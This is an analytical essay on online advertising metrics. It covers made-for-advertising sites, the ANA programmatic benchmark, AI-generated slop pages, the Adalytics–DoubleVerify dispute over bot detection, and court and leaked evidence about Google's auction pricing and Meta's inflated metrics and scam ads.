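Publishers built made-for-advertising sites to score well on viewability, so these sites combine the extremal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law. Jounce estimates that the sites' share of web auctions grew from about 5% in early 2020 to nearly 30% by mid-2023. The publishers did not necessarily break any law, because the sites delivered what buyers had asked for.

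### What the ANA benchmark has measured since

After ANA published its first results in June 2023, agencies and ad platforms began offering to block made-for-advertising sites. Spending on these sites fell sharply. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a quarterly follow-up based on the same kind of logs, puts their share of spending between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025. The share rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

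These figures overstate the improvement somewhat. The 15% in the original study referred to websites, but the benchmark has since added connected television, as HispanicAd's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study* reported, and television has no made-for-advertising sites. In the first quarter of 2026, only 42.3% of the benchmark's spending went to the web. If all the made-for-advertising spending was on the web, it made up about 2.6% of web spending, which is still a fall of more than four-fifths from 15%.

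The benchmark's main index is the share of all spending that, after fees, buys impressions that are measurable, viewable, free of invalid traffic and not on a made-for-advertising site. The index was 36.0% in the 2023 study and 43.9% in 2024. It then fell for a time before ANA (2026) announced a record of 45.1% for the second quarter of 2026, only 1.2 points above the 2024 figure.

ANA also divides the advertisers into a better and a worse half, and the results for the last three quarters are hard to reconcile.

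| Quarter | All advertisers | Better half | Worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.3% | 56.7% | 37.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43.3% | 54.0% | 32.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.1% | 52.3% | 31.1% |

The overall index rose by almost nine points while both halves got worse. In the first row, the figure for all advertisers is below the figures for both halves, which is impossible for an average of the same companies calculated the same way. ANA presumably used different methods or groups for the two calculations. Until it explains the difference, the recent rise in the index is weak evidence that advertisers' buying has improved.

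The sample has also changed. The number of advertisers supplying data grew from 21 in the third quarter of 2025 to 66 in the first quarter of 2026, but their total spending rose only from $142 million to $160 million, so average quarterly spending per advertiser fell from $6.8 million to $2.4 million. A fixed group of advertisers would give a more reliable trend.

ANA (2026) split the advertisers into halves by their index scores, so one half was bound to score higher. It nevertheless treated the first-quarter gap between 54.0% and 32.1% as a sign that good management improves results. The higher-scoring half did no better on fraud or made-for-advertising sites, where its losses were slightly larger. Its advantage came from buying ads that were viewable and that verification companies could measure. ANA also concluded that quality reduces cost, because the higher-scoring half paid $5.45 per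 thousand impressions and the other half paid $7.40. One quarter later, the higher-scoring half was paying more, $7.90 against $6.55.

### When the index becomes the target

ANA encourages advertisers to optimise for the cost of a qualifying impression and suggests automating the decisions. Its main example is the consumer goods company Kimberly-Clark, which cut that cost by 31.4% and got 45.7% more qualifying impressions per dollar. The two figures are the same result, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.314) is about 1.46. The result shows that a company can improve the measure if it tries, but not that Kimberly-Clark sold more.

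ANA (2026) reports case studies from late 2025 in which advertisers that optimised for quality cut their cost per conversion by nearly 40%. Cost per conversion is closer to what an advertiser wants. However, these are selected successes, and ANA's account does not indicate that the advertisers used holdout tests.

Changing the measurement tools can raise the index without changing the ads viewers see. Suppose an advertiser spends $100,000 on television ads and a verification company can measure only half of them. If the television app adds the right software, the other half can also qualify, and the index rises. ANA (2026) found that measured viewability on connected television could vary from 0% to 100% for identical ad space, depending on the measurement tools. Connected television accounted for 41.6% of the benchmark's spending in the second quarter of 2026.

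Another is to find bad pages that aren't on any list yet, and language models have made those cheap to produce. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body against ad fraud, searched the benchmark's data for "AI slop", meaning mass-produced pages that software writes to earn ad money, with little human input or value to readers. TAG (2026) estimates that 1.3% to 2.4% of open-web spending went to such pages. They did better than clean sites on the usual measures:

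| | AI slop | Clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewable | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Cost per 1,000 qualifying impressions | $7.08 | $6.15 |

About 88% of the AI slop was also on made-for-advertising sites, which the index excludes if the list of them is up to date. Existing tools did not catch the other 12%, so viewable ads there could count as good ones. An advertiser that simply minimises the cost of a qualifying impression would tend to avoid these pages because they are more expensive, while one that pays extra for high quality scores would tend to buy them. Across advertisers, the share of spending on AI slop ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%.

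The index is still more useful than viewability alone, and ANA and its partners found and published these weaknesses themselves. But it relies mostly on the list of bad sites to separate good pages from bad, and someone has to keep extending that list.

### Ads shown to bots that weren't hiding

The benchmark's most reassuring figure is for invalid traffic, which took 0.1% of spending in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.69% in the original study. Publishers, supply-side platforms and DSPs all filter out suspected bots before an advertiser buys anything, so one would expect few to remain.

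However, the figure depends on verification companies recognising the remaining bots. If a company catches 83% of them, a reported rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.12%. If it catches 23%, the true rate is 0.43%, and if it catches 1%, the true rate is 10%. The benchmark's quality labels come from these companies' logs, so it can't be used to measure how many bots they miss.

Adalytics, a research company that analyses ad data for advertisers, started with visitors it already knew to be bots. Its March 2025 report, *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, uses the records of three web crawlers that had visited more than two million websites over seven years. One belongs to HTTP Archive, which studies how websites are built. Another is URLScan, which security researchers use to inspect suspicious pages. Adalytics did not name the company behind the third. None of the crawlers was meant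 for fraud. They saved the pages they loaded, including the ads and their code, so Adalytics could see which companies had delivered an ad to a bot.

HTTP Archive's bot normally identifies itself in its user agent, a line of text that a browser sends with every request. That user agent has long been on an industry list of known bots, so checking it against the list should be enough to detect the bot.

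Adalytics nevertheless found that thousands of brands' ads had reached bots over at least five years. Its findings on the three main companies that check for bots differ in strength:

- **Integral Ad Science (IAS).** In the sample, its tool for publishers labelled 17% of visits by self-declared bots as human. For bots that didn't declare themselves, the figure was 77%. Sometimes the tool recognised a bot, and ads loaded anyway.
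- **DoubleVerify.** Some ads shown to bots, including ads for the US Navy, carried code that referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. This suggested that the advertiser had paid to avoid bots and reached one regardless.
- **HUMAN.** Google, The Trade Desk and many other platforms that had announced partnerships with HUMAN, formerly White Ops, delivered ads to the bots. This is the least direct of the three findings, because it doesn't establish whether HUMAN had checked those particular impressions or what it concluded.

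Adalytics also writes that some clients' log files and invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. Those records are private.

The method can prove that a bot received an ad, but not how often this happens. Every visitor in the data was a bot, so without human traffic there is no rate to compare with the benchmark's 0.1%. A company could miss 17% of these crawlers even if they accounted for only a tiny part of its clients' spending.

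*AdExchanger* asked more than a dozen people in the industry how such obvious bots could get through, and its article *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* reports several theories. A supply-side platform doesn't have to include the user agent in a bid request, so the software that decides whether to bid may never receive it. Lists of data-centre addresses may be out of date, or companies may hesitate to block those addresses because some real people browse through them. A former IAS employee claimed to have seen the company run its bot detection on only half of all traffic, but a bot-detection specialist thought such sampling could not explain failures over several years.

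### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify (2025) answered that Adalytics had confused showing an ad with charging for it. DoubleVerify can check for bots before the bid, to prevent the ad from being shown to them, and again afterwards. It says that if routine bot traffic gets past the first check, the second removes those impressions from the number the advertiser has to pay for.

DoubleVerify examined the report's 115 examples involving alleged bots. It found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them. For another 10, it had already deleted the records under its normal policy. It matched the remaining 43 to its logs and reports that it had marked every one as invalid after the ad appeared. It also says that in many recent cases, the advertiser had switched off the pre-bid check or the platform didn't support it.

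DoubleVerify also objected to the phrase "declared bots". More than 90% of the public examples came from URLScan, which by default looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that identifying itself as a bot "would defeat the purpose of the tool". The code about a bot-avoidance charge came from a demand-side platform (DSP), and in at least one case the advertiser had not turned the service on.

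These objections weaken the report's claim that DoubleVerify failed at an elementary task, and they show that a label in an ad's code is poor evidence of what an advertiser bought. But HTTP Archive's bot does identify itself, and a DoubleVerify customer gave AdExchanger log files showing ads delivered to the bot. DoubleVerify's perfect score covers only 43 examples, and DoubleVerify did the scoring itself.

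The billing argument also has a gap. DoubleVerify can remove an impression from its own count, but the DSP sends the bill, and somebody has to make sure the two agree. Jay Friedman, chief executive of the agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that a refund from a verification vendor would not cover the cost of the ad space and data. An ad shown to a bot may also have given the bidder false training data before anyone marked the impression as invalid, much as fake leads do.

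Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Adalytics sells its services to advertisers that distrust their suppliers, and DoubleVerify sells the product in question. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over the report in 2025.

The MRC has accredited DoubleVerify, but not Adalytics, to detect invalid traffic both before and after the bid. However, the MRC's standard requires companies to filter invalid traffic only after the ad has appeared. A company can therefore meet the standard while its clients' ads still reach bots, even if those clients pay extra to avoid them.

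### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides could resolve the billing question by joining four records for the same impressions: the crawler's record of the visit, the DSP's log, the verification company's label and the final invoice after refunds. Suppose a crawler received 1,000 ads, the verification company marked 950 as invalid, and the advertisers received credit for 600 of those. Detection would have missed 50 ads, and the advertisers would have paid for another 350 that had already been marked invalid. Those 350 would be a billing failure, which better detection would not fix.

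Adalytics has the first record and says it has seen examples of the last. DoubleVerify has the third. ANA's benchmark already matches the second and third for dozens of advertisers. Where the DSP's logs include the user agent, the benchmark's analysts could check it against the public list of bots to calculate the share of all impressions going to self-declared bots, which Adalytics' method can't measure.

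The sums may be modest. DoubleVerify estimates that its pre-bid check misses routine bots in less than 0.3% of impressions. For an advertiser spending $10 million at average prices, that comes to less than $30,000 before any refunds.

Disguised bots could cost much more, and no public list identifies them. To measure how many get through, a publisher could send its own disguised bots to its pages, mixed in with ordinary readers, without telling the verification company. The publisher would then compare the company's labels with its own record of which visits were fake. It would also have to count readers wrongly marked as bots, because a company could catch every bot by rejecting all visitors.

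## What internal documents and court findings show about platforms

Adalytics and DoubleVerify could not settle their dispute partly because each held records that the other couldn't see. Lawsuits and leaks have made some of Google's and Meta's internal records public, but some of this material is more trustworthy than the rest. A judge's findings after a trial are based on evidence that was tested by cross-examination, unlike the claims in a complaint. An internal document is usually genuine, but somebody chose which pages to publish.

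### How Google raised the price of a click

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads next to search results, through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The trial examined how Google's ad auction set prices because a company that can raise prices without losing customers probably has a monopoly, though high prices are not illegal in themselves.

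In simplified form, the auction multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the predicted click rate of its ad, and the ad with the highest score gets the top position. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept it there:

price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted click rate ÷ winner's predicted click rate

Suppose the winner bids $5 with a predicted click rate of 10%, and the runner-up bids $4 with a predicted rate of 5%. The winner pays $4 × 5% ÷ 10%, or $2. Google can raise that price by increasing the click rate the auction uses for the runner-up.

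| Runner-up's click rate in the auction | Runner-up's score | Winner's score | Winner pays per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the real prediction) | 0.20 | 0.50 | $2.00 |
| 6% | 0.24 | 0.50 | $2.40 |
| 8% | 0.32 | 0.50 | $3.20 |

The same ad wins in all three rows, and people click on it just as often. Only the price changes.

This technique is called squashing, and economists had discussed it openly for years. *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2013) credits it to a 2007 paper by Lahaie and Pennock, who suggested it as a way to increase revenue. In the usual published version, the auction raises every predicted click rate to a power s between 0 and 1, which shrinks the advantage of ads with high predicted click rates. The winner in the example pays $2.00 when s is 1, $2.38 when it is 0.75 and $2.83 when it is 0.5. Lahaie and Pennock observed that squashing reduces the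 overall value of the ad placements less than setting a minimum score does.

Another Google setting sometimes swapped the top two ads at random. An advertiser that wanted to be sure of the top position then had to outbid its rival by a wide margin. Higher bids also raise what the advertiser one place above pays.

The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes Judge Mehta's finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level". Google had argued that its ads had become more valuable to advertisers, and it appealed the ruling in January 2026. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, also agreed in testimony that a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing its algorithm. "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer," he said, according to the department's trial slides. His testimony is weaker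 evidence than the finding, because changing the algorithm can change the result of any auction.

Mehta also found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's normal fluctuations. By a rough calculation, an advertiser whose average price per click varies by 20% from week to week for unrelated reasons needs about 128 weeks of data before a 5% increase and another 128 after it to detect the change with a t-statistic of 2. Google can detect the same change almost immediately because it can apply the new setting to a random share of millions of auctions.

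Automated bidding makes an increase in click prices even harder to see. When clicks become more expensive, software with a target cost per acquisition (CPA) buys fewer of them and keeps the reported cost per conversion close to the target. The advertiser sees fewer conversions, which could have many causes.

Mehta also found that Google had made its text ads worse by giving advertisers less information about which searches had triggered their ads and by no longer letting them opt out of having their keywords matched to similar searches. His September 2025 remedies require Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, according to Digiday's *Google won't have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial*. Advertisers can therefore learn when to look for a price increase, but not how much the price of their own clicks rose.

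### Last Look and Project Bernanke

A second case concerned Google's tools for ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publisher ad servers, the software a publisher uses to choose an ad for each space. She also found that Google had illegally tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists Last Look among the policies that Brinkema identified as strengthening the monopoly.

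Last Look took advantage of publishers' attempts to get more competition for their ad space. A publisher would collect bids from other exchanges first and pass the highest one to Google's ad server as a minimum price. This gave Google's exchange the price it had to beat. If the highest outside bid was $4.00 and Google's bidder valued the space at $6.00, the bidder could win with $4.01. Without that information, it might have bid $5.00 to be safe. The publisher lost the 99-cent difference, and advertisers that bought through Google may have benefited.

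A group of states led by Texas described Google's Project Bernanke in a separate lawsuit, and in 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* found details in a court filing that Google had not redacted properly. According to the states, AdWords (now Google Ads), Google's buying tool for advertisers, sometimes withheld its second-highest bid from the exchange's second-price auction. It charged the advertiser as if it had submitted that bid, paid the publisher less, and put the difference in a pool. It then used the pool to win other auctions that its advertisers would have lost.

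Here is how this could work for two ad spaces, leaving out Google's normal fees:

| | Without Bernanke | With Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| **Space 1:** AdWords bids $10 and $8, best outside bid $5 | | |
| Advertiser pays | $8 | $8 |
| Publisher receives | $8 | $5 |
| Added to the pool | None | $3 |
| **Space 2:** AdWords bids $6, best outside bid $7 | | |
| Winner | Outside bidder | AdWords |
| Publisher receives | $6 | $7 |
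| Taken from the pool | None | $1 |

The first publisher loses $3 and the second gains $1. The outside bidder loses a space it valued more than the AdWords advertiser did. If Google spends the remaining $2 on similar auctions, its average fee looks unchanged, so a publisher that checked only the average would find nothing wrong. Google's filing confirmed that the program existed and that publishers did not know how it worked. Google denied that the program was improper and compared the data the program used to the data other buying tools have.

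### Rules for a bidder that Google still owns

The Justice Department asked Brinkema to make Google sell its exchange. On 2 September 2026 she refused and ordered changes in Google's conduct instead (Axios, *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business*, 2026). According to the Department of Justice (2026), these include limits on bidding that favours Google's own products, and Google has agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* reports that Google had also promised not to use Last Look, which it says it stopped using years ago.

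Montoya, a critic of the ruling, points out that AdWords may still send bids to Google's exchange when advertisers instruct it to meet return-on-investment goals. This exception could be large, because a target return on ad spend (ROAS) looks very much like such an instruction. If Google's software predicts a better return on Google's exchange, someone has to decide whether the prediction is unbiased. The court will appoint a monitor, and the order lasts six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. The order places no data-sharing or interoperability requirements on DV360, Google's DSP for large advertisers.

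The government had warned in a Department of Justice brief that rules of this kind would force Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives". It also presented evidence that Google had invented new tactics whenever it dropped an unpopular one. Google replied in its own brief that distrust is not a legal ground for a breakup, and offered the monitor access to its data, technology and employees. The department has left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

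### Three disputed numbers at Meta

The disputes about Meta's metrics concern the numbers advertisers see before and after they buy. In September 2016 Facebook, as the company was then called, disclosed that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos for two years. It had divided total viewing time by the number of views that lasted at least three seconds, when it should have divided by everyone who started the video. The size of the error is therefore easy to work out:

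reported average ÷ true average = all plays ÷ plays of three seconds or more

Facebook said it had overstated average viewing time by 60% to 80%, which implies that 56% to 63% of plays lasted at least three seconds. Advertisers who sued claimed the overstatement was 150% to 900%, which implies that only 10% to 40% did. Both estimates could be right for different videos, since many videos started automatically as people scrolled past.

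The advertisers also alleged, citing internal records, that Facebook's engineers had known about the problem since 2015. Facebook denied hiding the problem and said it had not affected anyone's bill. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $40 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided when it had learned of the problem.

The class action *DZ Reserve v. Meta* is about "potential reach", the number of people Meta tells advertisers a campaign could reach. *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, alleges that the figure may have been inflated by 200% to 400%. For people aged 18 to 34 in Chicago, the figure was allegedly about four times the number of real people with accounts. The firm says internal documents from 2017 and 2018 confirm that senior executives knew duplicate and fake accounts were inflating the figure. Meta has answered that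 the figure is only a planning estimate and that Meta never bills anyone for it.

Meta's answer doesn't fully address the plaintiffs' argument that the number made them buy more ads and pay more for them. If a shop budgets one cent for each person it could reach, and the tool reports 400,000 people instead of 100,000, the shop spends $4,000 instead of $1,000, and the same people may see its ad four times as often. When many advertisers do this, they also bid up each other's prices. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) accuses Meta of defrauding its advertisers, but nobody has yet had to prove how much of their spending depended on the number.

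The case is now more than eight years old. In March 2024 an appeals court upheld the class of advertisers seeking damages. It held that they could prove as a group that the number mattered and that they had relied on it, according to *Case Updates* from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had argued against this. A trial was due to start on 14 October 2025, but that August Meta asked to move the dispute to private arbitration. The judge refused, then cancelled the trial date after Meta appealed. On 2 December 2025 he ruled again that Meta had given up its right to arbitration by waiting seven years. Cohen Milstein still lists the case as current.

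The newest claim concerns Shops ads, which lead to a shop inside Facebook or Instagram. In August 2025 Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, filed a complaint with an employment tribunal in London. According to PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads*, he says Meta's data scientists found in early 2024 that the reported return on ad spend for Shops ads was 17% to 19% too high. Meta had allegedly counted shipping and tax as revenue, although the merchant doesn't keep that money. He also alleges that Meta's other ad products and those of Google and Amazon don't count shipping and tax this way, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Latest Whistleblower Report; It's QVC, But A Nightmare Dystopia* (2025).

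If a customer buys $100 of goods and pays another $18 in shipping and tax, an ad that cost $25 has a return of 400% on the goods but 472% on the total. An automated bidder with a target of 400% that counted the total could spend $29.50 to get this sale, 18% more than the advertiser intended. The reports on the complaint don't establish whether Meta's bidder used the inflated figure.

Purkayastha also alleges that Meta subsidised Shops ads in its auctions without telling advertisers. TipRanks' *Former Employee Accuses Meta of Misleading Advertisers* puts the alleged subsidy at $160 million in free ad placements during testing, which Mark Zuckerberg allegedly approved. A subsidy would make Shops ads look better than they were, because Meta would be paying part of the cost. An advertiser that moved its budget to Shops ads for this reason would see its return fall when the subsidy ended.

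Meta says the allegations are without merit and that it is defending the case, according to Storyboard18's *Whistleblower claims Meta inflated Shops Ads performance* (2025). In Mumbrella's *'A crack in the wall'*, Meta said it had "full confidence" in its performance review processes, which addresses why Purkayastha lost his job but not how Meta counted revenue. TipRanks reports that a judge thought the claim could have merit but declined to keep him in his job until a full hearing. The official record, the Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), lists a decision published on 28 August 2025. Even the full hearing may not settle whether Meta inflated the performance of Shops ads, because a British whistleblower needs to show only that he reasonably believed what he reported.

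### What Meta's documents say about scam ads

The most detailed internal records are about fraudulent ads. Reuters published investigations of these ads in November and December 2025, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. In late 2024 Meta estimated that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A separate document puts annual revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. Meta estimated that it showed people 15 billion of these ads a day.

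Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but declined to give it. The estimate also overstates what Meta would lose by removing the ads. As in Meta's holdout tests, the runner-up's ad would fill the space, so Meta would lose only the difference in price.

Automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned only those with a probability of at least 95%. We can work out what this threshold implies. Let H be the harm from leaving a fraudster on the platform and C the cost of banning an honest advertiser. If a ban is the only option, it makes sense when:

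p × H > (1 − p) × C

A 95% threshold treats banning an honest business as 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudster. Out of 1,000 advertisers who each have an 80% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would keep about 800 fraudsters to avoid banning about 200 honest businesses. The classifier may have estimated these probabilities accurately. People at Meta decided how to weigh the two mistakes, and the victims of the scams had no say.

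For suspects below the threshold, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make them pay more to win an auction. Suppose a suspect bids $20 per thousand impressions, the next bid is $8, and Meta counts the suspect's bid at half its value. The suspect still wins, but pays $16 instead of $8. If the next bid were $12, the suspect would lose. Google's squashing also made the winner pay more, but it raised the runner-up's score, whereas Meta lowers the winner's.

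A penalty that halves the number of scam ads and doubles their price leaves the platform's income from them unchanged. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total revenue. If that is right, the penalty worked to some extent and Meta did not profit from it overall. But the higher price did not protect the people who still saw the ads.

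Meta's ad personalisation was likely to show more scam ads to people who had already clicked on one, because it treats a click as a sign of interest. This was an ordinary success by the delivery system's measure, but it also made the people most easily fooled by scams the easiest for scammers to reach.

The rules for reviewers were a proxy too. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and the company's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, including ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a Meta presentation.

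Other documents describe a financial limit on enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, so the limit was less than 4% of that amount. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The team could also have removed more than 4% of these ads without exceeding the limit if other advertisers had bought the space.

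Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some large advertisers collected more than 500 flags without being shut down. Meta may have favoured large customers, but the counts alone don't show this because large advertisers also run more ads. For example, an advertiser with 500 flags on 100,000 ads has a far better record than one with eight flags on 100 ads.

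The best evidence comes from China, because Meta tried a remedy there and then stopped. Meta estimated that 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and again let new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

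Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Fewer reports could mean fewer scams, but people may also have stopped reporting because they got no response. An internal document from 2023 estimated that Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

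According to the documents, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating Meta over ads for financial scams. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued the company over scam ads, citing Reuters' reporting. Meta denied the claims. It had planned internally to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

### Drift or design

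The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) classifies the scam ads as an AI incident and attributes them to Meta's blocking thresholds and business decisions. Those two causes need different remedies. An owner will want to fix a system that has drifted from the owner's goal once somebody points out the problem. But if the system is doing what its owner wants in a way that harms other people, better measurement won't help unless a customer, a court or a regulator sees the results.

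An outsider often can't tell from a system's behaviour whether the company knows about a problem. Personalisation that sends scam ads to people who click on them works the same way whether or not anyone at the company knows. The same is true of the skewed audiences that led to Meta's 2022 settlement over housing ads. Looking at who profits isn't reliable either, because a company can benefit from an honest mistake. Not all of Facebook's mistakes were in its favour, and in November 2016 it disclosed that it had also undercounted the videos people watched to the end.

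What a company did after it discovered a problem is more informative, especially if it had a remedy that worked. The repeat scam ads probably started as drift, but leaving them alone became a choice once Meta's staff had written about the problem. Meta's retreat in China is stronger evidence of a choice because the company had seen the share of banned ads fall by half. Squashing was deliberate from the start, since Google's engineers had a prediction of the click rate and the auction used a different number.

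Companies can also have several goals at once. Meta set targets for reducing scams and a limit on what the reductions could cost. The company looks responsible in a document about the targets and cynical in one about the cost limit, though both may describe the same plan.

### Which documents become public

Lawyers and journalists look for the most damaging documents, and they usually find some because large companies produce so many documents. If one in 100 internal discussions of a metric contained a sentence that would look terrible in court, someone who searched 200 discussions would have an 87% chance of finding at least one such sentence, even at a company that handled the metric well. An angry email from one employee is therefore weak evidence of what the company did. A launched auction setting, an approved threshold or a budget limit is better evidence, because it records a decision.

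The bias can also run the other way. Mehta and Brinkema criticised Google for failing to preserve employees' internal chats, many of which were set to delete automatically. Settlements keep other records from becoming public, as in the case about Facebook's video metric. Because people mostly sue wealthy companies, we know far more about Google and Meta than about the small ad networks that Uber could not identify.

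We can't tell from these documents how often platforms put revenue ahead of their customers, because nobody has published the ordinary decisions for comparison. Google's new monitor could collect better evidence by taking a random sample of all proposed changes to Google's ad auctions and recording what the engineers expected, what their experiment found and whether Google launched the change. If Google regularly launched changes that raised prices without improving the ads, and rejected changes that did the opposite, that would be much stronger evidence than any single email.
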